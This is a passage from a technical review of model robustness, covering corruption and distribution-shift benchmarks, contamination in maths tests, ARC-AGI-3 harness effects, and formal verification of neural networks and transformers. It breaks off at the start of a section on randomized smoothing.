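Saxena and colleagues also computed the mean corruption error, with the Gemma model as the reference. The largest Qwen model did best, at 62.9 per cent. But its advantage over Gemma is no greater on damaged pictures than on undamaged ones, where it makes errors on 9.3 per cent of questions and Gemma on 14.7 per cent, a ratio of 63 per cent. InternVL3.5-8B has a mean corruption error of 81 per cent, somewhat worse than its ratio of 74 per cent on undamaged pictures, which suggests that damage affects it more than it affects Gemma.

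A second measure takes account of how much a model uses the picture at all. Let A be its accuracy with the original picture, A₀ its accuracy with no picture, and A′ its accuracy with the damaged one. The relative corruption error is

(A − A′) / (A − A₀).

On MMBench, including the pictures raises accuracy by 46.7 points on average. Turning them upside down lowers accuracy by 10.3 points, or 22 per cent of that gain, and strong rescaling removes 66 per cent of it. A loss of 100 per cent would mean that the damaged picture was no more useful than having no picture.

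This measure of robustness is less reliable on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, because pictures add only 11.9 points on average, and a model that hardly uses the pictures will look robust to damage in them. Two changes to the images lower Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 7.4 points, slightly more than the 7.1 it gains from having pictures. The researchers describe these changes as truly adversarial, but the difference of 0.3 points amounts to one or two questions. In other cases the same model seems to benefit from damage, but these gains are also smaller than the standard error of about 2 points.

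This also helps to explain the results for reasoning models. Two Qwen models trained to reason at length before answering scored 43.5 and 50.0 per cent on undamaged MMMU-Pro pictures, compared with 31.5 and 35.2 for the versions of the same size that answer directly. Damaging the pictures also lowered their scores more, by up to 19 and 23 points compared with 7 and 9, perhaps because they relied more on the pictures. On MMBench, strong rescaling still lowered their scores by about 30 points. Reasoning did not recover the information that the damage had hidden, and it also did little to help ordinary models with adversarial images.

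Increasing model size did not improve robustness either. The Qwen models with 4 and 30 billion parameters each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8 per cent of settings, while InternVL3.5-4B did so in 9.8 per cent. Robustness varied more between model families than between sizes, but all the models are open and small by current standards, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial ones.

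### When the right answer changes too

MMBench scores fell by 6.9 points when the pictures were mirrored, 10.3 when they were turned upside down, and 10.1 when their colours were inverted. Saxena and colleagues call the last two drops catastrophic for such trivial changes, and suggest that the models are strongly biased towards the usual orientation of objects.

The scoring, however, still counts only the original answer as correct. If a question asks what is to the left of the table, mirroring the picture changes the right answer, and a model that answers correctly for the mirrored picture gets no credit. Mirrored writing is also hard for people to read. The scoring problem is worse with inverted colours, because a red bus becomes cyan and a model that accurately answers "cyan" is marked wrong.

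The 6.9 points lost to mirroring amount to about 60 questions out of 869. If a few dozen questions depend on left and right or on written words, they could account for much of the loss. Turning a picture upside down causes the same problem for questions about what is above or below. Other questions, such as which animal is shown, keep their answers. A fairer test would drop the questions whose answers change, or correct the answers, and count the errors again. Until then, these three figures are best read as upper limits on the errors the changes cause.

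The objection applies much less to blur, noise and compression, which don't move objects or change their colours. Strong damage can still make a question impossible to answer by removing the detail it depends on. Some of the losses from strong rescaling may come from such questions, so the smaller loss from mild glass blur is better evidence of how robust the models are.

### The same answer with less support

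Counting right and wrong answers can also hide harm. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, looked at how 13 models divide probability among the options of a multiple-choice question, using 19 types of corruption at five strengths. One of their measures is

C = |k − p_max|,

where p_max is the probability of the model's chosen option, and k is 1 if that option is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A low value means that the model is confident when right and unsure when wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 with a clear photograph and 0.4 with a blurred one, and still prefers it to the others. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but C has risen from 0.1 to 0.6, and a little more blur may well tip it into an error.

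Researchers found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the model's probabilities less reliable. Some wrong answers became right by a narrow margin, while many answers that were already right received lower probabilities. This kind of increase in accuracy is not evidence that a model handles corrupted images well.

Sui and colleagues selected 849 questions from 4,000 candidates, favouring those on which three small models kept changing their answers as the damage to the image increased. This makes differences between models easier to see, since many ordinary questions get the same answer however damaged the image is. But it also means that models change their answers more often on this set than they would on typical questions. They say the set measures sensitivity to corruption rather than general ability.

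## Text and tasks unlike the training data

Researchers could test how much CLIP depends on training with drawings by finding and deleting the drawings in a public collection of web images. Outsiders can't do this for most large language models because developers train them on much of the public web and rarely disclose exactly what they used. A text that looks unusual to a person may therefore have appeared many times in a model's training data.

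In *GLUE-X*, a study of language models under distribution shift, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) noted that it was unclear how to define such a shift for models like ChatGPT while their training data remained secret. Publishing the data doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) couldn't establish whether the public training data of the OLMo2 language models included the test sets they used. Searching so much text requires an enormous index, and indirect tests for signs of memorisation were mostly inconclusive.

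When test questions appear in a model's training data, researchers call it contamination. The model can then answer those questions from memory, so its score may be a poor measure of how well it would answer new ones.

Inputs can differ from the training data in several ways. The task may be familiar but the text may come from a new source, as when a model trained on film reviews is given product reviews. The input may also be a known problem with the details changed, or a new kind of task.

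### New sources

*GLUE-X* builds on GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Yang and colleagues trained models on eight GLUE tasks and tested them on 15 data sets from outside GLUE. For example, a model trained to tell positive from negative film reviews also had to classify reviews of restaurants and products. The study covers 21 models, but the main comparison leaves out GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which the researchers prompted with examples instead of training. The other 19 have 12 million to 774 million parameters.

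On average, these models lost 20 per cent of their original score. The best of them, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, while people fell from 87.1 to 80.1. The results varied widely between tasks. ELECTRA-large was slightly better than people at judging reviews from new sources, scoring 94.7 against their 92.4. At judging whether sentences were grammatical, it scored 37.9 and people scored 59.0, on a scale where guessing gives about 0. This task accounts for nearly half of the gap between the average scores of ELECTRA-large and people.

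On most tasks, models with higher original scores also did better on the new sources, and the relation was roughly linear, as it is for image classifiers. However, models that did better on the original test did worse on one set of paraphrases. Yang and colleagues suggest that this can happen when a test set is small. Increasing model size helped only a little. A T5 model with 61 million parameters lost 18.6 per cent of its score, and one with 738 million lost 17.0 per cent.

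All 19 models date from 2020 or earlier, so the size of these losses says little about current ones.

### From one shifted test set to another

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether models that perform well on one new source of text also perform well on others. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained OPT and OLMo2 models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on at most 128 examples from one data set, and measured accuracy on that data set and seven others at many points during training.

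Simply correlating the accuracies on two of the other sets would be misleading, because training tends to raise accuracy on all of them. The researchers removed this common cause with a partial correlation:

1. For each shifted test set d, fit a curve f_d that predicts the accuracy on d from the accuracy s(t) on the original data at the same point t in training.
2. Subtract the prediction from the accuracy that the model actually reached, s_d(t), which leaves a remainder e_d(t) = s_d(t) − f_d(s(t)).
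3. Compute the correlation between the remainders for two test sets, ρ = corr(e_A, e_B).

Suppose that at some point in training the curves predict 70 per cent on test set A and 60 per cent on B, but the model scores 74 and 57, leaving remainders of +4 and −3 points. If positive remainders on A usually come with negative ones on B, the partial correlation is negative. The remainder resembles effective robustness, except that the curve comes from one model at different stages of training instead of from many models.

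Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern in the correlations between test sets. The same two sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations didn't strengthen with model size.

Noise may explain part of this inconsistency. After training on the SNLI dataset, the largest OPT model scored between 49 and 54 per cent on three of the seven shifted sets, where guessing would score 50. The remainders on those sets are mostly due to chance, so their correlations should be unstable. Noise is a weaker explanation for the largest OLMo2 model, which scored between 65 and 74 per cent on the same three sets. The study also covers only one task.

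A claim that a language model handles unfamiliar text well needs evidence from several test sets, because a model's scores can vary widely between them. An OPT model, for example, scored 86.0 per cent on one shifted set, MNLI, and 49.7 per cent on another, PAWS.

### Changed names and numbers

Mathematics problems allow a more controlled test because a program can change the details and compute the new answer. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems, has been public since 2021, so later models could easily have been trained on it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same solution steps.

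Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on problems whose names and numbers had been changed, and 21 did better on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, but they also argued that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

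Memorised answers would produce this pattern, since a memorised answer stays right when a name changes but not when a number does. Harder arithmetic would also produce it. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the numbers in a similar range, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that the new versions contain systematically larger numbers.

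Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the open models and fitted this formula to each model's answers:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b·V + c·γ + u_q.

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and u_q is the difficulty of problem q, which all its versions share. γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the problem. It is about 3.8 for a problem containing 20 and 300, and about 5.8 for one containing 200 and 3,000. If b is still clearly negative with γ in the formula, larger numbers can't fully explain why the model does worse on new versions.

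Without γ, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. Including γ removed the significance for four of the eight. Writing the solved examples in the prompt in any of four new ways removed it for five of the eight.

This weakens the case against the models but doesn't settle it. With only 100 original problems, a model that gets 80 per cent right has a standard error of 4 points, so a real drop of 2 or 3 points could easily be missed. But the fact that 21 of 25 models did better on the originals is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 problems, and if those happen to have easy numbers, every model benefits.

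The models were also mostly small. All but one of the open models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, according to *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, an earlier critique. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) still gives the original interpretation, that the drop is a sign that models had memorised part of GSM8K.

Researchers can exclude memorisation by controlling the training data completely. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes iGSM, a program that generates school-style problems with more than 90 trillion possible solution structures. Researchers can train a model on short iGSM problems and test it on longer ones, knowing exactly what was in its training data. This shows how such models learn, but not whether a commercial model has memorised GSM8K.

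### Irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses to maths problems that seemed relevant but didn't affect the intended answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 per cent with the added clauses, and even GPT-4o's fell from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent.

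Contamination probably does not explain GPT-4o's drop in accuracy, because it did almost as well on problems with new names and numbers as on the originals. The added length is also an unlikely cause. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), adding a harmless clause lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points when models answered directly and by 1.6 points when they wrote out their reasoning.

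The remaining explanations are weak reasoning and faulty questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 rerun, makes a good case that the questions were at fault. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their altered questions, so the rerun used Claude Opus 4.6 to write similar clauses for 945 problems. The models' accuracy fell about as much on these problems as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant, and judged that only 117 were.

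In one rejected clause, a review had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which could well change the total. A clause that passed offered a discount on orders larger than the one in the question. On the remaining 117 problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically significant.

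The result for GPT-4o is the most informative because the rerun used the version current in 2024. That version also handled the checked clauses, so better questions, rather than better models, explain the difference. Someone who mentions that some kiwis were small may want the listener to leave those kiwis out.

This check is limited because a language model chose which clauses to keep, and it may have kept those that language models ignore most easily. Claude Opus, used as a second checker, accepted 36 per cent of the clauses, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-5.5, though the losses in accuracy were not significant with either selection. With 117 problems and an accuracy near 95 per cent, the standard error is about 2 points, so a small loss could go undetected. A better test would have people judge the clauses and then solve the problems.

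Newer models still do poorly on problems that have no answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strengths, to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. The stronger models mostly handled new formatting and wording, but did badly when they should have declined to answer, especially when the question rested on an impossible premise. This may have the same cause as the kiwi error. A model that treats every question as sensible will use every number in it, and will also give an answer when none exists.

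### New kinds of task

Unlike an image classifier with a fixed list of labels, a language model can attempt any new kind of task that someone can describe in text. The two therefore can't be compared on new tasks, and the main difficulty is finding tasks that are truly new.

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to try to solve this problem. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded, now runs the tests. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The official test tasks stayed private so that models couldn't memorise them.

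Keeping a test's tasks private no longer seems to be enough to make them unlike the training data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can have a model generate millions of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. Its evidence that models have had such training is that Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the tests. This shows that Gemini had learned the format, but not that the private tasks were in its training data or that its developers had deliberately trained it on similar ones.

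ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and made the 110 private ones different and harder. It included a game only if at least two of ten people who tried it completed every level. A game can therefore count as "solvable by humans" even if most testers didn't finish it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

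The score measures efficiency as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and a model needs a larger number a, the level's score is

(h / a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes one fifteenth of the total, so a model that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7 per cent.

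When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, on the semi-private set of 55 games.

### Two scores for one model

The two results come from different harnesses, the programs that show the model each state of the game, pass on its moves, and determine what it can see of earlier turns. With the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The table shows Astra's scores, in per cent, at each reasoning level.

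| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest setting than without it at the highest. The model and the games were the same, so its failures on the standard harness must have come largely from losing track of its earlier work rather than from an inability to understand the games.

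OpenAI had found a smaller effect when it tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra on private games support OpenAI's explanation.

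Comparing scores from different harnesses doesn't measure progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which is still a large rise from 0.50 per cent in six months.

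The higher score also doesn't mean that the adapter solved the games for Astra. A harness can come close to doing that. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game with a harness that researchers had designed around a few public games, but it stayed at 0.0 on another. OpenAI's memory features are general enough that it also uses them in its products, and they helped on games that its engineers weren't supposed to have seen. The adapter score is probably more relevant to someone deciding whether to use Astra, though the standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

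Neither score measures how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. Developers have had the public games since March and could have trained models on many similar ones. Such training is less useful for the private games because they differ from the public ones, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of it Astra received without knowing the training data.

Practice can't fully explain the result, because it could teach a model how to explore an unfamiliar game but not the rules of a game it has never played. With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, so it must have worked out most of the rules quickly during play. ARC Prize doesn't claim that this is human-level general intelligence. Its games have fixed rules and a definite goal, which many real tasks lack.

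## Proving robustness by exact search and bound propagation

A certificate, unlike an attack, must cover every permitted input. For small networks, a program can find one by checking all the ways the network can behave on those inputs.

### Splitting each unit into two cases

Many image classifiers consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of the values in the previous layer and outputs max(0, z). It is "off" when z is negative and "on" otherwise. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two such units,

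a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, 2x − 1),

and let the output be the margin m = a − b + 0.25. The margin is the correct label's score minus its rival's, so the network is robust on this interval if m is always positive.

Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and its smallest value is easy to find.

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
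| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| on | off | 0 to 0.5 | x + 0.25 | 0.25 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | 1.25 − x | 0.25 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

The margin is at least 0.25 in every possible case, which proves robustness. But the number of cases can double with each unit, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex, a 2017 program by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. It first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, then repairs units whose outputs don't match their inputs. It splits a unit into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail. If the constraints of a case contradict each other, the program discards that case and everything that would have branched from it.

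Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed adversarial example is quick, but every known method for finding one or ruling it out can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Their proof translates 3-SAT into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition gives three alternatives and at least one must be true. A network's inputs can take any value in a range, so the proof uses ReLUs to restrict them to 0 or 1. In the example above, a − b is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive between them, so requiring a − b = 0 for an input between 0 and 1 leaves only those two values.

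NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many large instances are still easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a yearly contest between verification programs. One benchmark was a set of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four programs solved all 100, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each.

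### Carrying limits from layer to layer

Bound propagation is faster because it doesn't consider the cases separately. In its simplest form, it computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit from the limits in the previous layer. In the example, x lies between −1 and 1, so a lies between 0 and 1. The sum 2x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so b also lies between 0 and 1. The margin is then at least 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75.

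This limit is correct but useless because it allows a negative margin, which never occurs. It combines a = 0 with b = 1, which cannot both hold because the first requires x to be at most 0 and the second requires x to be 1.

Methods such as CROWN lose less by keeping limits that depend on the input. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

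For the second unit, l = −3 and u = 1, so b is at most (x + 1)/2. For the first unit, a is at least αx. Together they give

m ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.25.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the smallest value of the right-hand side is again −0.75. With α = ½, the two terms in x cancel and the limit rises to −0.25, which is still not enough to prove robustness. Every α gives a valid limit, so a program can search for the best one by following the gradient, much as in training.

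Splitting only the first unit proves that m is at least 0.25, which the limits alone couldn't prove. If the first unit is off, x is at most 0, so the second unit is off too and m is 0.25. If it is on, a equals x, and x lies between 0 and 1. The sum 2x − 1 then lies between −1 and 1, so the upper limit on b tightens to x, and m is at least x − x + 0.25 = 0.25.

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, combines these steps:

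1. Compute a lower limit on the margin over the whole region, adjusting the slopes α to raise it. If the limit is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Look for an adversarial example. If the search finds one, the network is not robust at this input.
3. Otherwise, split a unit that could be on or off and compute new limits for both cases.
4. Drop every case with a positive limit, and keep splitting the others until none remain or time runs out.

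Fixing a unit in the middle of a deep network doesn't simply shorten the range of an input, as it did in the example, so the program accounts for the split with an extra number, the β in the name. In a case where z is at least 0, m is at least m − βz for any β that isn't negative. The program can therefore compute a lower limit on m − βz over the original region, choose β to make that limit as high as possible, and use the result as a lower limit on m. This avoids solving a separate set of linear constraints for each case, and a graphics processor can handle many cases at once.

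SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program in the same contest, shows how much splitting matters. It looks for adversarial examples and then tries bound propagation with optimised slopes, but never splits. On one set of small networks, it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139.

### What current programs can prove

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of VNN-COMP 2026, or 94 per cent, by proving the property or finding a counterexample. It had also won a smaller contest the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). In 2026, the average time limit per task ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark. The table shows its 2026 results on six of the 24 benchmarks.

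| Task | Parameters | Time limit per task | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence vectors (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
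| ImageNet pictures (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu networks in the first row, with 300 units each, were the main test for Reluplex. Ladner and colleagues note that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. Three programs now solve each of the 186 tasks within two minutes, though faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

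The solved fractions don't measure how often a proof would succeed on an ordinary picture. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks and left out pictures that plain CROWN could already handle, which makes those tasks harder than average. The VGG-16 result probably overstates the success rate. That network is by far the largest in the table, but its tasks allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values, and a small region of allowed changes leaves few units undecided. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. In another benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 tasks on networks that had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

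A better measure is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and that a program proves will keep that label under any change within the budget. Konstantin Kaulen trained networks to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, for up to 1,000 seconds each. At a budget of 2/255, one network had 83.54 per cent clean accuracy and 66.04 per cent certified accuracy, with 6.58 per cent of pictures undecided. At 8/255, a network of the same design had 57.19 per cent clean accuracy and 35.49 per cent certified accuracy, with 1.34 per cent undecided.

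For that last network, the true robust accuracy must lie between the 35.49 per cent established by proof and the 36.83 per cent measured under attack, so the two bounds almost meet. This comes with a large loss of accuracy. The network classifies fewer unaltered pictures correctly than the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench does under attack (73.71 per cent), although that figure is only an upper bound on the RobustBench network's true robust accuracy.

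A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In VNN-COMP 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. NeuralSAT, which placed well, had 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

Such errors can be hard to detect. The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, while no other program reported more than 123. The benchmark's makers had removed images for which an attack found an adversarial example, so counterexamples to any false proofs are unlikely to be found, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose such errors. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Its perfect score needs independent confirmation before it counts as progress.

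Rounding also casts doubt on some proofs. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a margin very close to zero can change sign depending on the software that runs the network.

### Why attention loosens the limits

A ReLU network multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights. A transformer, the design behind most language models and many vision encoders, also multiplies uncertain values by each other. Its attention step computes a score for each pair of tokens from a query vector q of one and a key vector k of the other,

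s = (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + q_d k_d) / √d.

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The model uses these weights to average information from the tokens.

Suppose q and k have 64 entries each, and the limits from earlier layers show only that every entry lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Each product of matching entries then lies between 0.81 and 1.21, and their sum lies between 51.84 and 77.44. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives a score between 6.48 and 9.68. The exponential of the score can therefore vary by a factor of e³·², or about 24.5, although each entry varies by only 10 per cent either way. If the model divides its attention between two tokens with such scores, simple limits place the first token's weight only between 4 and 96 per cent.

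Part of that range is impossible, because both scores use the same query. The difference between them is q · (k − k′)/8, where k′ is the second token's key. This can be at most 64 × 1.1 × 0.2 / 8 = 1.76, instead of the 3.2 that separate limits allow, so the weight must lie between about 15 and 85 per cent. Zonotopes keep track of such connections. They describe each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, so an unknown with the same effect on two values cancels when the program subtracts one from the other. But they can only approximate products and exponentials, and the remaining range is still wide.

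Bound propagation computes each layer's limits from the loose limits of the layer before it. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that the errors accumulate with depth until the final limits carry no information.

Attention itself isn't always fragile. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs attention networks that a short argument proves robust. The highest score in each row is so far above the others that no permitted change alters which token ranks first. The softmax weights also change by at most half as much as the scores, with both changes measured by Euclidean length. If a verifier fails on such a network, the cause is that its bounds are too loose.

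### Transformers that programs have verified

Zhouxing Shi and colleagues adapted bound propagation to transformers in 2020, and Gregory Bonaert and colleagues used zonotopes for the same purpose in DeepT (2021). More recent papers such as *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) try to tighten the bounds on the softmax step.

The networks are still tiny. The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026 have two or three layers, and a language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large. They label about 60 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Their makers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values by an amount that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, whose scaling is fixed after training. Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 tasks at a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the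 usual budget for these pictures.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests models as large as GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to see whether small changes to the input vectors can alter the most likely next token. It estimates limits on the effect of these changes from the network's derivatives and multiplies them by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, random sampling and attacks found no violation in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 reduced the share of inputs that passed at a radius of 0.002 from 54 to 40 per cent. Passing is useful evidence of stability but not proof, because the limits are estimates validated by sampling, which may have missed the worst case.

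### One proof for millions of sentences

For text, a common restriction allows an attacker to replace words only with listed synonyms. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five synonyms, the attacker has six choices per word, including the original, which gives 6¹⁰ or about 60 million versions of the sentence. Testing them all would prove whether any substitution changes the model's prediction, but it would take far too long, and each additional word with five synonyms multiplies the number of versions by six.

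Bound propagation can cover all the versions in one calculation. The program draws a box around each word's vector, large enough to contain the vectors of its synonyms, then computes limits on the classifier's output that hold for every combination of points in the boxes. Two 2019 papers, one by Robin Jia and colleagues and the other by Po-Sen Huang and colleagues, used interval limits in this way. The boxes also contain points that belong to no word, so the proof may fail because of one of those points even if the classifier is right on all 60 million sentences.

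Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, reduce the waste by training the word vectors first, so that related words lie close together. They then train a transformer to classify text without changing those vectors. For each sentence, they search for the largest radius ε at which zonotopes can prove that the label stays the same. The sentence gets a certificate if

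δ ≤ ε,

where δ is the largest distance from a word to any of its listed alternatives, measured by the entry that differs most.

The main task was to predict from a description of a person whether their income exceeds $50,000. The certificates covered changes to words related to gender, and the required radius δ was 0.0003. Two models both had 88 per cent accuracy, but the one with eight transformer blocks got certificates for 90 per cent of 50 sentences, and the one with ten blocks for only 12 per cent. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, a three-block model had 95 per cent accuracy and got certificates for half of the test sentences.

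The fall from 90 to 12 per cent may mean that the deeper model changes its answer more often, or only that two more blocks made the limits too loose. Testing the alternative words directly would help to show which. The special training also makes the certificates easier to get, because it places "male" and "female" at almost the same point. That suits a model that should ignore gender, but a general language model has to distinguish the two words.

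Another approach checks a classifier on whole sentences and their rewordings. In the safeNLP benchmark of VNN-COMP 2026, a separate model turns each sentence and its rewritten versions into vectors of 30 numbers. The verification program must prove that a small classifier gives the same label throughout the smallest box that contains those vectors. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks, and 61 per cent of the boxes contained a counterexample. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof doesn't cover the model that produces the vectors, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

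### No agreed property for a free-form answer

Every proof needs an exact statement of what must hold, and faster programs or tighter bounds wouldn't provide one. For ACAS Xu, engineers can state it as limits on five numbers that describe two aircraft and a condition on five output scores. For an image classifier, the label must stay the same. For a model that writes an essay or gives medical advice, there is no agreed definition of a correct answer that a program could check.

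Requiring the same text is too strict, because differently worded answers can be equally good. The GPT-2 test requires only the same next token, which is too weak because two answers can begin with the same word and then contradict each other.

One could ask instead for a proof that the answer is never harmful, but harm has no formal definition either. Kezins and colleagues try to define it by example. They pass 10,000 toxic texts through a safety classifier and draw a box around the vectors in its last hidden layer. The remaining step is a weighted sum, so the lowest score in the box is exactly

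w₁ · (l₁ or u₁) + … + w_d · (l_d or u_d) + c,

where l and u are the ends of the box, c is a constant, and each term uses whichever end makes it smaller. This involves no loose limits and takes almost no time, even for a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B.

Kezins and colleagues tested three classifiers, and for each one, every arrangement of boxes contained points that the classifier would label harmless. They call these points safety holes, but they can't recover a text that would produce any of them, so some or all may not correspond to real text. The boxes also define harm poorly. For the Llama classifier, a single box built from 9,900 of the toxic texts contained only 23 per cent of new ones, so a proof for the whole box would not have covered the other 77 per cent.

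A judge model could supply the missing definition of a harmful answer, and a verifier could then try to prove that no permitted prompt leads to an answer the judge labels harmful. The proof would remain valid even if the judge missed a harmful answer, so a user could still receive one. The verifier would also have to propagate bounds through the language model once for every token of the answer, and through the judge as well. Statistical methods avoid this calculation by bounding the probability of a bad output instead of ruling it out, but they still need a definition of a bad output.

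## Certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it avoids the layer-by-layer calculation. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the most common output. The more often that output occurs, the larger the certified radius. The certificate applies only to this voting procedure, and the network on its own may still have adversarial examples inside the radius.

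### Voting over noisy copies

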